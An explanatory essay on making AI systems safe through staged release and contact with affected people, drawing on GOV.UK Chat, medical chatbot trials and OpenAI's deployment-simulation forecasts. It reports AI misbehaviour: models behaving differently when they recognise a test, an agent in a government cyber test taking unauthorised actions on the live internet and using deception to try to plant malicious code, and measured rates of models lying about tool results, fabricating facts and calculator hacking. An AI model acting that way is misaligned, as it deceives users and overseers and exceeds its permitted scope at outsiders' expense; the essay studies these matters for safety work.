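# Keeping AI Systems in Contact with the People They Affect as a Way to Make Them Safe

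## What it means to keep an AI system in contact with the people it affects

Developers usually test an AI system on chosen questions, score its answers, fix what problems they can, and then release it to the public. Some people who build and study AI think this leaves out too much, because a system's safety also depends on who uses it, what for, and for how long. They would rather release the system gradually, listen to its users and to others it affects, and keep changing it in response.

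In late 2023, the makers of GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about subjects such as tax, benefits and visas, began testing it with some hundreds of invited users. They could instead have checked a few thousand answers against official guidance in their own offices and, if the score was good enough, released the chatbot to everyone at once. That would have taught them a fair amount about its accuracy. *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2024) reports that nearly 70% of the invited users found the answers useful, but accuracy fell short of what a government site demands. The team made changes and then tested the chatbot with people who run businesses. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that development and trials took two and a half years in total.

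An early pilot also showed that some users dismissed the risk of mistakes because they trusted the GOV.UK name, according to UKAuthority's *GDS reports progress on GenAI chatbot for GOV.UK*. They might have worried more about a chatbot with the same error rate and an unknown brand. The danger came from combining a fallible tool with a trusted institution, so the team had to watch people use the tool to see it. Scoring the answers would not have revealed it.

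"Relational safety design" is a convenient label for building and overseeing an AI system so that its safety is tested and maintained through continuing exchange with users and others it affects. The label covers several converging ideas and is not the name of an established school. Researchers mostly use "relational safety" more narrowly, for the effects of companion chatbots on people who grow attached to them. Picano and Niyato (2026), in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, define harm in this sense as sustained use undermining a person's psychological wellbeing or emotional autonomy. Each reply may look acceptable while the series of them draws someone away from human company. *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) likewise warns that tests of single replies cannot detect the problem, and *From Reliance to Overreliance*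 (2026) reviews cases of users who withdrew from other people as they spent more time with a companion chatbot. The wider approach includes these harms, but it also applies to systems such as a chatbot that answers tax questions, and to affected people who never use a chatbot.

Three groups support this approach for different reasons. Developers, including OpenAI, argue for iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of systems and using what they learn from each one to make the next safer. Safety engineers, whose field developed around missiles, aircraft and chemical plants, hold that nobody can determine whether a part is safe without examining the whole system in which it works. Ethicists who start from care and relationships ask how a system affects the ties between people and their say over their own lives. Work on socioaffective alignment and Civic AI shares this concern. For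 example, *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes evaluating the relationship between a person and a system, whereas the usual training methods evaluate single outputs or principles. These groups are uneasy allies because developers have commercial reasons to release early, and safety engineers have long distrusted such reasons.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

The argument rests mostly on the engineers' idea. Its best-known statement is *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. An engineer can't determine it by testing the valve alone, because it depends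 on what the valve connects to.

A car can crash even when its brakes are reliable. For example, a driver may brake too late and hit the car in front even though the brakes work exactly as designed. Better brakes of the same kind would change little, but a longer gap between the cars would prevent the crash.

Accidents can happen even when every part does its job. Leveson's example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost during its descent. When the landing legs unfolded, they produced spurious signals, as expected. The software treated the signals as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software would each have passed a test on their own.

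Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology brought this distinction to current AI policy in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first International AI Safety Report. That report, a survey by 96 experts, defined the safety of an AI system as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe objects that this definition describes a model's reliability. High reliability isn't enough for safety, because a face recognition system that makes fewer mistakes does more damage when used by someone who wants to persecute a group. Reliability isn't always necessary either. AI weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but live measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes, so the system as a whole is safe. Dobbe concludes that AI models cannot be safe in isolation.

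For a chatbot, "the system" includes much that users never see. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies one of the engineers' methods to advanced AI, counts input filters, output monitoring, identity checks, content moderation and incident response as parts of the system, and treats safety as depending on how they interact. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) add procurement, review procedures and staff incentives. They regard benchmark scores and resistance to attack as necessary facts about a component, but not enough to establish safety. In their most telling case, Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX-8 had already performed well in a military tanker. The subsystem worked differently in the new aircraft, in ways the pilots did not know about, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

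The idea has gained ground. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives "system safety assessment" its own heading, separate from system evaluations. But the idea is easy to take too far. A model that can explain how to make a weapon is dangerous in almost any surroundings, and testing the model alone reveals most of what matters about that danger. Kroll and colleagues also decline to consider risk from hypothetical future systems, but the distinction between part and whole doesn't require this.

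Control engineering links this theory to contact with users. *Engineering a Safer World* lists four things a controller needs to keep a process within safe limits: a goal, a means of acting on the process, a model of how the process behaves, and a way of observing its state. A developer who releases a chatbot and then stops observing how people use it lacks the fourth, and the developer's model of that use soon goes out of date. Delay matters too, because a complaint that takes a month to reach anyone who can act on it delays the correction by a month.

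### The working cycle

The developer tests the system, rehearses its release, gives limited access to it, listens to feedback, corrects it, and then either widens access or stops. After a substantial change to the system, the developer starts again with testing.

Testing here means running a model on chosen inputs under fixed conditions, with no real user depending on the result. One form is red teaming, a practice borrowed from cybersecurity in which testers try to make the system misbehave. Nobody gets hurt in these tests, and the developer can repeat them on the next version. But a test reflects its designer's assumptions. Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger, in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, recall that engineers designed crash-test dummies and seatbelts around the average male body and assumed the results held for everyone, while women died in crashes at much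 higher rates.

Unlike valves, some AI models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) notes. A model's recognition that it is being tested is usually called evaluation awareness. Leveson concedes in a footnote that heat or magnetic interference can alter a part's reliability. The problem is greater with a language model, because the test itself may alter the model's behaviour.

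A deployment simulation comes closer to real conditions. The developer replays recorded conversations with real users and has the unreleased model write the next reply, but nobody acts on those replies.

An AI system is deployed once people put it to real use, inside or outside the company that made it, so an unreleased model that employees rely on for their work is already deployed. A staged release starts with a small or restricted group and sets conditions for letting in more people. GOV.UK Chat, for example, went through two public pilots. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions in them. On 26 March 2026 the team made it available in the government's app without publicity, and announced it only after weeks of use. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) reports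 over 7,800 users and 15,000 questions in those weeks, with performance similar to that in the latest pilot.

Developers have several ways to listen to the people their system affects. They can collect user signals, which are traces of people's reactions, such as a thumbs-up, a complaint or the decision to keep talking. They can also run an A/B test, giving a new version to randomly chosen users and comparing their outcomes with those of users on the old one. The GOV.UK team also used slower methods. Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots* mentions diary studies, surveys and a manual review of more than 1,000 questions and answers.

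All of these methods reach users, but the affected people include everyone whose interests a system touches. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that helped to allocate care to high-risk patients in the United States. It used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill a patient was. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The patients had no way to rate the model's output, and most would not have known there was anything to complain about. In *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, Valenzuela and Harding (2024) report that a participant at a Stanford meeting said some communities may need a hearing before they even have access to the technology.

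Once a fault is known, the developer can change the model or its surroundings. Changing the model generally means post-training, which shapes how a model responds after its initial training on a large body of data. In a common method that Valenzuela and Harding explain, researchers collect people's preferences among the model's outputs, train a second model to predict those preferences, and use its predictions to score the original model as they adjust it. The choice of people matters a great deal, because relying on a narrow group can make the model less useful to everyone else. Changes to the surroundings are often quicker, and in the GOV.UK case they included work on how to make users aware that the chatbot can be wrong. The developer may also need to roll back, returning users to an earlier version. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the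 Wild*, point out that repairs to a live system must be fast, which rules out retraining the whole model.

This way of working is most likely to mislead developers when they decide whether to widen access. Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, a paper on healthcare, argues that when no losses occur, people conclude that the risk has fallen, although only their perception of it has changed. Suppose, for illustration, that the GOV.UK chatbot gave a dangerous answer once in 50,000 questions. There would have been about a three-in-four chance of seeing no dangerous answers in the 15,000 questions of the quiet launch. By May 2026 the app had 563,000 registered users, by Trendall's figures, and if each asked two questions, they would get more than twenty dangerous answers. A clean record in a small group is good evidence against common faults, but the developer needs some other reason to be confident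 that there are no rare and serious ones.

### Contact without safeguards

The standard warning about contact with the public is Tay, an experimental chatbot that Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit unveiled on Wednesday 23 March 2016 to converse with people on Twitter. Users found out how to make it produce offensive tweets, and by Friday the company's head of research, Peter Lee, was apologising for its "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. Tay had closer contact with the public than most systems on trial do, and that contact ruined it.

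Microsoft had reason to expect better, because two years earlier it had released a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China, where millions of young people wrote to it, often when they were heartbroken or out of work. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* recounts how commentators compared the two. The bots differed in language and audience, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment, but it fits the engineers' account that good behaviour with one set of users was weak evidence of how a bot would behave with another. Releasing the bot to a smaller group first, or having a person review its posts before they appeared, might have limited the damage.

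Relational safety design adds contact with the people affected to other protections. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers as also increasingly combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less harm. But Vadlamani and colleagues describe a competitive race in which companies put immediate release ahead of careful evaluation. A company in that race can easily present its haste as a wish to learn from users.

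System safety gives little support to relying on accidents to reveal what is unsafe. Leveson calls this habit "fly-fix-fly" and argues that engineers must put more effort into preventing the first loss as the damage a single accident can do increases. In a policy paper on AI companions, the American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) asks for the default to change from "ship then see" to "prove then scale". Dobbe is harder on developers than either, because he thinks the sensible course for many safety-critical uses may be to leave general-purpose AI out and build something simpler that engineers can analyse. A developer who takes that seriously has to be willing to stop at the first step of the cycle, before any user has seen the system.

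## Deciding what to test in the lab and what only use can show

In the first step of the cycle, a developer has to decide which questions about a system it can settle by testing and which it can answer only once people use the system. The answer depends on the kind of harm. A developer has to observe confused taxpayers to learn how they phrase their questions, but it should know whether a model will help someone make a weapon long before the public can use it.

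### One model, two behaviours

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, use the formula B = f(M, S, C) to argue for looking beyond the model. B is how the system behaves in use. M is the model, meaning the numerical weights that training produced. S is the scaffolding around the model, meaning its standing instructions and memory, the documents and tools it can reach, and the screen through which people use it. C is the context, which includes who the users are, what they are doing and who oversees the work.

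Their example is a pair of medical advice tools that run on the same model. When someone asks about a drug interaction, Tool A returns the model's first reply. Tool B makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. Any test of the model alone gives both tools the same score, so a hospital can't use such tests, however many it runs, to tell which behaviour it is buying. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the available kind of data can't determine it.

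Vishwarupe and colleagues also checked what existing benchmarks measure. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with fixed scoring. Two coders from outside the team read the papers and documentation for 16 benchmarks and rated each from 0 to 2 on eight aspects of interaction, such as whether it tests if a model can clear up a vague request. All 16 scored zero on verification support, which means helping users check an answer, for instance by flagging doubts or citing a source. τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools, scored 1 for letting users steer how the model works, and the other 15 scored zero. The coders agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

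Using real conversations doesn't solve this by itself. WildBench draws on more than a million logged chats, but it scores single replies against a checklist, so it shows little about where a conversation is heading.

The audit covers only published benchmarks, and companies may test for these things privately. The coders also gave borderline cases the lower score. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that researchers from another field, with other concerns, would have chosen different categories and got different results.

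The formula allows S and C to change behaviour but doesn't specify by how much. For some dangers, such as a model that can explain how to make a weapon, the effect may be very small.

It also gives no reason to think that only real users can reveal the effect of scaffolding. Vishwarupe and colleagues measured that effect in a laboratory by running three models under four sets of instructions. Coders then rated 180 transcripts without knowing which instructions the model had received. Instructions to help the user check the answer raised Claude Opus 4.7's verification score from 0.42 to the maximum of 2. The same instructions had no detectable effect on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, which scored 0.33 under all four sets. Each combination of model and instructions had only about 15 transcripts, so the study could have missed a small effect, but the difference between the two models is large.

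Context is harder to bring into a laboratory. But evidence from use has a similar weakness, because a trial measures B only for its own participants and setting. If a hospital tests a tool with its senior doctors and then gives it to patients, C has changed, and the result may not hold. Microsoft had this problem when it went from XiaoIce to Tay.

### How far test scores mislead

A system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which surveys evidence published before December 2025, calls this general problem the "evaluation gap".

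Some of the gap comes from poor tests. Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which models can often answer correctly by using shortcuts. Even a sound test can miss what matters in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models tuned to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. In a medical study, models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers over more than 300,000 real interactions. Testers also can't anticipate every failure. Sometimes rewording a harmful request is enough to get past a model's safety training.

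These problems need different remedies. Better questions would deal with the shortcuts. Researchers measured the warm models' extra errors, so a developer could have done the same before release if it had thought to look. The strongest reason for contact with real use is that it can reveal failures nobody has thought of.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured the effect of scaffolding by giving the February 2026 versions of six leading models the same questions directly and through three common kinds of scaffold. The questions tested social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy, and whether models refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. The analysis covers 60,112 scored answers.

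Two of the scaffolds each changed the share of safe answers by less than one percentage point on average. One let the model work in steps with simple tools, and the other had a second copy of the model criticise the first draft. A third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered the share by 7.3 points. It splits a task into parts, sends each part to a separate call to the model and combines the results.

When map-reduce split a multiple-choice question, it often dropped the answer options, so the separate calls treated it as an open question. Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open questions could move scores by about 5 to 20 points, even when the questions were otherwise identical. He scored the two formats by different methods and attributes this difference to the measurement, not to any change in the models. Some of the apparent loss of safety under map-reduce may therefore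 come from how it was scored.

The averages also hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, the map-reduce scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 do worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 do better by 18.8. An engineer who had seen the effect on one of these models and expected the same on the other would have got even its direction wrong. The formula matters here because nobody could have predicted B from separate knowledge of M and S. But across the whole study, the choice of scaffold accounted for only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark.

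Gringras concludes that developers must test each configuration they intend to use, which they can do without any users. He built most of the testing software with Opus 4.6, which was also one of the six models under test, and he asks an independent team to repeat the work.

### Tests with people in them

Neither of these laboratory studies measured what happens when a person has to act on the answers, but a team at Oxford under Andrew Bean did, in a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that nearly 1,300 people read medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out or a new mother who was constantly exhausted and out of breath. Participants had to say what the condition might be and what to do about it, such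 as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital. Some used a chatbot, and the others used whatever they normally would, such as a web search or their own judgement.

The chatbot users made no better decisions than the others, although the models did well on standard tests of medical knowledge. Participants often didn't know what to tell the chatbot. Slight changes in a question produced very different answers, and people struggled to separate good advice from bad when a reply contained both.

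Adlam's *LLM chatbots look smart in tests* identifies the models as GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. All three came out in 2024, and current models know more medicine. They may not close the gap, though, because a user who leaves out the crucial symptom will mislead a good model too. A chatbot with scaffolding like Tool B's, which asks for missing information, might help these users more than a more capable model would.

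The researchers also tried simulated patients, but according to EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?*, those tests did not predict how badly real people would do either. This is a problem for developers who hope to replace test users with software.

The trial found that chatbot users did no better than the control group, not that they did worse. The result is easy to overstate because some of the replies were certainly bad, and Rebecca Payne, the lead doctor on the study, warns that asking a chatbot about symptoms can be dangerous.

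The participants in the trial weren't ill. They worked from scripts, and no one's health depended on their decisions, so by the definition used here it was a controlled evaluation, even though it involved people. It exposed a serious weakness without harming any patient. Adam Mahdi, its senior author, compares such testing to clinical trials of medicines. The results may still not match real use, because people might describe an invented headache differently from their own.

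In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool used in live care at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers there, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship, see most kinds of patient. AI Consult reads the notes as the clinician writes them and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the visit until the clinician looks at it, but the clinician makes every decision. The tool ran on GPT-4o, which was about a year old when the study came out.

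The researchers compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits in 15 clinics, and independent physicians reviewed the records for clinical errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is one diagnostic error avoided in about every 18 visits and one treatment error in about every 14.

It is uncertain whether the tool helped patients recover. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the tool group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers work mainly for Penda, which made the tool, and OpenAI, which made the model, so an independent repeat would be useful.

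Much of what Penda learned was about how the tool fit into clinicians' work and had little to do with GPT-4o's knowledge of medicine. Clinicians had to press a button to use an earlier version, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The team then considered running the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, but testing showed that this was too late, because the clinician had usually explained the next steps by then and found it uncomfortable to take them back. At one point, dismissing a red alert triggered another check, which could produce another red alert. Early versions also raised alerts over real gaps in the patient's history that no busy clinic could fill every time. The benefit grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool.

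The results from Korom and colleagues also give a reason for caution about automated scoring. Visits with the tool had 13% fewer treatment errors when physicians judged them, but 22% fewer when GPT-4.1 did.

The Oxford and Penda studies both tested GPT-4o. In the Oxford study, it gave no measurable advantage to untrained people who used it as a chatbot on their own. In the Penda study, it checked trained clinicians' work in the background and, after months of adjustment, was associated with fewer errors. The studies measured different things in different countries, so comparing them is an illustration rather than an experiment. Still, a developer could hardly have predicted both results from GPT-4o's medical exam score alone.

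### What the laboratory does better

Testers can deliberately search for errors. Suppose a medical chatbot recommends a fatal dose once in a million ordinary conversations. The error would take a very long time to appear in normal use, but testers who suspect it can write several hundred questions that make it likely, and may find it in an afternoon.

The same goes for hostile users. Bengio and colleagues point out that a red team can tailor its attacks to the system and search for the worst the system can do. They add that if a red team finds no fault, that is weak evidence that none exists, particularly if the team had little time or limited access. Results also vary with the team's members and instructions. Even so, if a developer skips this work, the first serious attack on the system will come from an actual attacker.

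Laboratory tests also make it easier to change one thing at a time. Gringras could ask a model the same question with and without a scaffold and keep everything else the same. In a clinic, the patients, staff and season also change, and even with almost 40,000 visits, Penda couldn't establish whether patients felt better. A/B tests give some of this control in live use, but only for outcomes that happen often enough to measure.

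All of this assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would outside it. Evaluation awareness can break that assumption.

Finding a fault early is also cheaper. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) makes this point but also calls for monitoring after release, because some harms only emerge then. It uses medical devices to show how the two can work together. Failures along racial lines, recorded in a United States Food and Drug Administration incident database, led to new guidance on who should be represented in trials before release. Developers could then test in advance for a harm that only use could reveal at first. The division between laboratory and field therefore shifts over time, and a developer who keeps good records of failures in use should be able to do more and more of the testing in the lab.

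### The cost of learning by exposure

Simple arithmetic can help a developer decide which harms it can leave for users to discover. If a harm occurs independently in a fraction p of uses, the chance that n uses pass without it is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. For a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once, the developer needs that figure to be 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, pn must be about 3, so the developer needs about 3/p uses.

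If each use has a probability p of causing a harm, the expected number of cases in n uses is np. When n is 3/p, that number is three, whatever p is. A rarer harm therefore takes longer to find, but the expected number of victims is the same.

That holds if the developer hears of every case. If it hears of only one in ten, the number of uses and the number of cases both go up tenfold.

| How often the harm occurs | Uses needed if every case comes to light | Cases to expect | Uses needed if one case in ten comes to light | Cases to expect |
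|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 30,000 | 30 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 | 3 | 1.5 million | 30 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 3 | 30 million | 30 |

The middle row is the rate imagined earlier for GOV.UK Chat, whose quiet launch brought in only a tenth of the 150,000 questions needed.

The figure of three applies to a trial whose length the developer fixes in advance. A developer who notices every case and stops the trial at the first one will have allowed only one. Few developers can count on doing this, because complaints take time to arrive and many people never complain.

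The calculation also treats all uses alike. A fault that affects only Welsh speakers will never appear in a trial without Welsh speakers, however long it runs. And the calculation counts each case equally, whether a person gets the wrong deadline for a tax return or an attacker gets working help with a weapon.

To decide what to leave to contact with users, the developer can ask whether three cases of the harm would be tolerable. Giving three people a wrong tax deadline would be a nuisance that the government can put right, but three deaths would not be a tolerable way to learn about a problem. If three cases would be intolerable, the developer has to deal with the harm before release by testing for it, designing it out, or keeping the system away from uses where it could arise. If lab tests can't show whether the harm would occur, that is a reason to hold the system back, because release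 could show it only by letting the harm happen.

### OpenAI's case for release and its critics

OpenAI is the best-known advocate of learning from release. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) covers almost two years of giving outside programmers access to GPT-3 and later models through an API, which let them build their own products on the models. The company had prepared mainly for dangers such as political disinformation and malware, but it went on to stop hundreds of people and groups who were misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

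Early on, OpenAI limited the length of the text that GPT-3 could produce, because past influence campaigns had involved people writing long pieces by hand. But in a pilot study, the limit did little to reduce violations of OpenAI's rules. The company came to think that short posts that amplify misleading material might be the greater risk. It also found that academic benchmarks often failed to reflect the misuse it was seeing.

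This is decent evidence that release reveals misuse that planners overlook. But the account is the company's own, and it doesn't compare these findings with what a good red team, or a few weeks spent studying ordinary spam, would have found. The surprises were also mostly ones that society can tolerate even if they happen hundreds of times. And OpenAI didn't rely on release alone, since it first gave GPT-3 to a small private group and ran safety tests beforehand.

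OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from 2025, draws from this experience the general principle that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The company once expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any mental task as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden leap. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. If that is right, people learn how to make the next system safe from experience with the current one, and society has time to adapt.

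*OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports replies from several critics, including Miles Brundage, the former policy lead and first author of the 2022 lessons. Brundage accepts iterative deployment and regards the cautious release of GPT-2 in 2019 as an early example of it. He objects to the burden of proof he sees in the newer document, under which a company keeps releasing models unless somebody has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

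The arithmetic supports his view, because a rule that treats the absence of incidents as permission to continue will nearly always miss the rarest harms.

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them, but that some of OpenAI's systems may differ greatly from what came before. In terms of the formula, experience with one M is a guide to the next only if the two are similar. OpenAI partly concedes this, since its document describes insights from earlier models as useful but not definitive. Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 reacted in opposite ways to the same scaffold, which shows that experience with one model can be a very poor guide to another. However, those two come from different companies, and successive models from one company may have more in common.

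The blogger thezvi takes a similar view in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, but he thinks several past models were already sudden jumps and the most important jumps are still to come. He considers this method worthwhile only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from AI, goes further. He warned that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before anyone has fully dealt with them, and he called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". His objection seems right for harms that fail the three-case test, but it is too sweeping for the rest. A developer can't anticipate every way people will misread a chatbot, and most misreadings do little damage before someone corrects them. Even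 for these, the Oxford trial gives his complaint some support, because it shows that a company can learn a good deal about users by testing with volunteers before anyone depends on the product.

OpenAI partly accommodates Chaudhry's worry. If a model's risks become unacceptable, OpenAI expects to test it in secure settings, and may restrict access to trusted users or release only tools that the AI has developed. The dispute is then about when a model is too risky for wide release, and who has to prove what before it is released. The document leaves much of that to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks.

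### When a test reaches outsiders

Keeping a dangerous test in the laboratory protects the public only if the test cannot affect anything outside. In July 2026, containment failed in a cybersecurity test run by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The Institute was testing AI agents, which are models that can use tools and take many steps on their own. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised actions on the live internet, some of which targeted real people and organisations. Of the 19 such actions the Institute counted, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent used deception to try to get malicious code into a public software project.

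According to the technical paper that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, the attempts failed and the Institute knew of no harm to anyone. The paper leaves open how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. The Institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had gone on from 25 to 28 July, so most of the delay seems to have come before the Institute noticed it.

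Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that recent tests of other agents had also exposed gaps in how testers monitor and contain them. The problem therefore extends beyond one institute's mistake.

The runs are weaker evidence about the products that people can buy. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* notes that neither model was on sale in the configuration tested. The testers had also switched off the filters that guard GPT-5.6 Sol against misuse in cyberattacks. Different scaffolding could change the rate, and might make it much lower.

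For the testers, though, the rate was high. The behaviour appeared in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%, and at that rate 3/p is only 37 runs, so it was easy to find. But it also exposed outsiders who had never agreed to take part. Laboratory tests can therefore put people at risk too, whenever the agent can act outside the test. Cutting the internet connection removes that risk, but it also makes the test less like the work people give agents, much of which is online.

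## Rehearsing a release on recorded conversations

A developer can replay old conversations in a deployment simulation to learn from ordinary users without exposing them to a new model. OpenAI's report on its tests of one model, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), describes a pilot of this method before the model's release in March. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) then examined how accurate the method's forecasts are. They work at OpenAI, whose method they are judging, but they report the method's failures in detail.

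This method lets a developer find a fault without exposing users to it. By the 3/p rule, the developer should still expect about three bad replies, but they are in a file that no user sees.

### From old conversations to a forecast

The researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent use of an older model. They cut each conversation off right after the sampled message and call what remains the prefix. The new model replies to each prefix in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product. An automated audit then searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.

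The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix the instructions that a grading model uses to measure each one. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast. If the company releases the model, they run the same graders on real conversations with it and compare the two rates. This comparison can prove the forecast wrong, so the exercise is a proper prediction, unlike most benchmark scores.

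Williams and colleagues write the forecast as r_c(X → Y), where c is a kind of misbehaviour, X is the model that writes the new replies, and Y is the older model whose users supplied the prefixes. One kind of misbehaviour is lying about tools, which means misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result. In live use, GPT-5.2 did this in 65 of every 100,000 replies. When GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from GPT-5.2's users, the rate r_c(GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.2) was 198.2 per 100,000. After release, GPT-5.4's rate in real use, r_c(GPT-5.4), was 206.8 per 100,000. This was about three times GPT-5.2's rate, and the forecast was only about 4% too low.

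### Twelve out of thirteen

The study covers four releases that reason before they answer: the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It draws on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's emotional dependence, and nine concern the model's conduct, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished work it hasn't done.

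The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler ways of forecasting. One uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly. The other assumes that every rate will be the same as the previous model's.

When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), against 7 of 13 (54%) for the challenging prompts. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeats both percentages but omits the small number of cases behind them. Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts concerned extremist content. None of the models had failed any of those prompts, so the scores showed no change and counted as wrong. Without these three cases, the simulation still leads, but only by 9 to 7 out of 10.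 The challenging prompts cover only nine kinds of content. Over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation got the direction right for 84% of the large changes.

The 1.5-fold condition also depends on hindsight. A developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet know which rates will change.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold in its forecast rates, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 15 or 7. Forecast and realised rates also correlated strongly across 60 comparisons (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). That correlation is limited evidence of accurate forecasting, because some faults are always far more common than others, and copying the old rates would also produce a good correlation.

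Even rough rates show how often a model fails in real use, which hard test prompts can't. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi doesn't much mind if someone can trick a model into hateful statements, as long as they are rare in practice, and he welcomes OpenAI's shift towards measuring real traffic. Tolerating rare failures seems right for hateful remarks, but not for help with weapons.

### Where the forecasts failed

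The researchers registered their hypotheses and scoring rule before they looked at the outcomes for GPT-5.4. If a forecast gives a fault the probability p, and K of N real replies turn out to have it, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

and a lower score is better. The heaviest penalties go to forecasts that treat a fault as almost impossible when it then occurs often.

The main hypothesis was that the simulation would score better than the assumption of no change. It did so for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse, and the registered test did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). Many rates had barely moved between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which made "no change" hard to beat. Some of the forecasts and outcomes, per 100,000 replies, were as follows.

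| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

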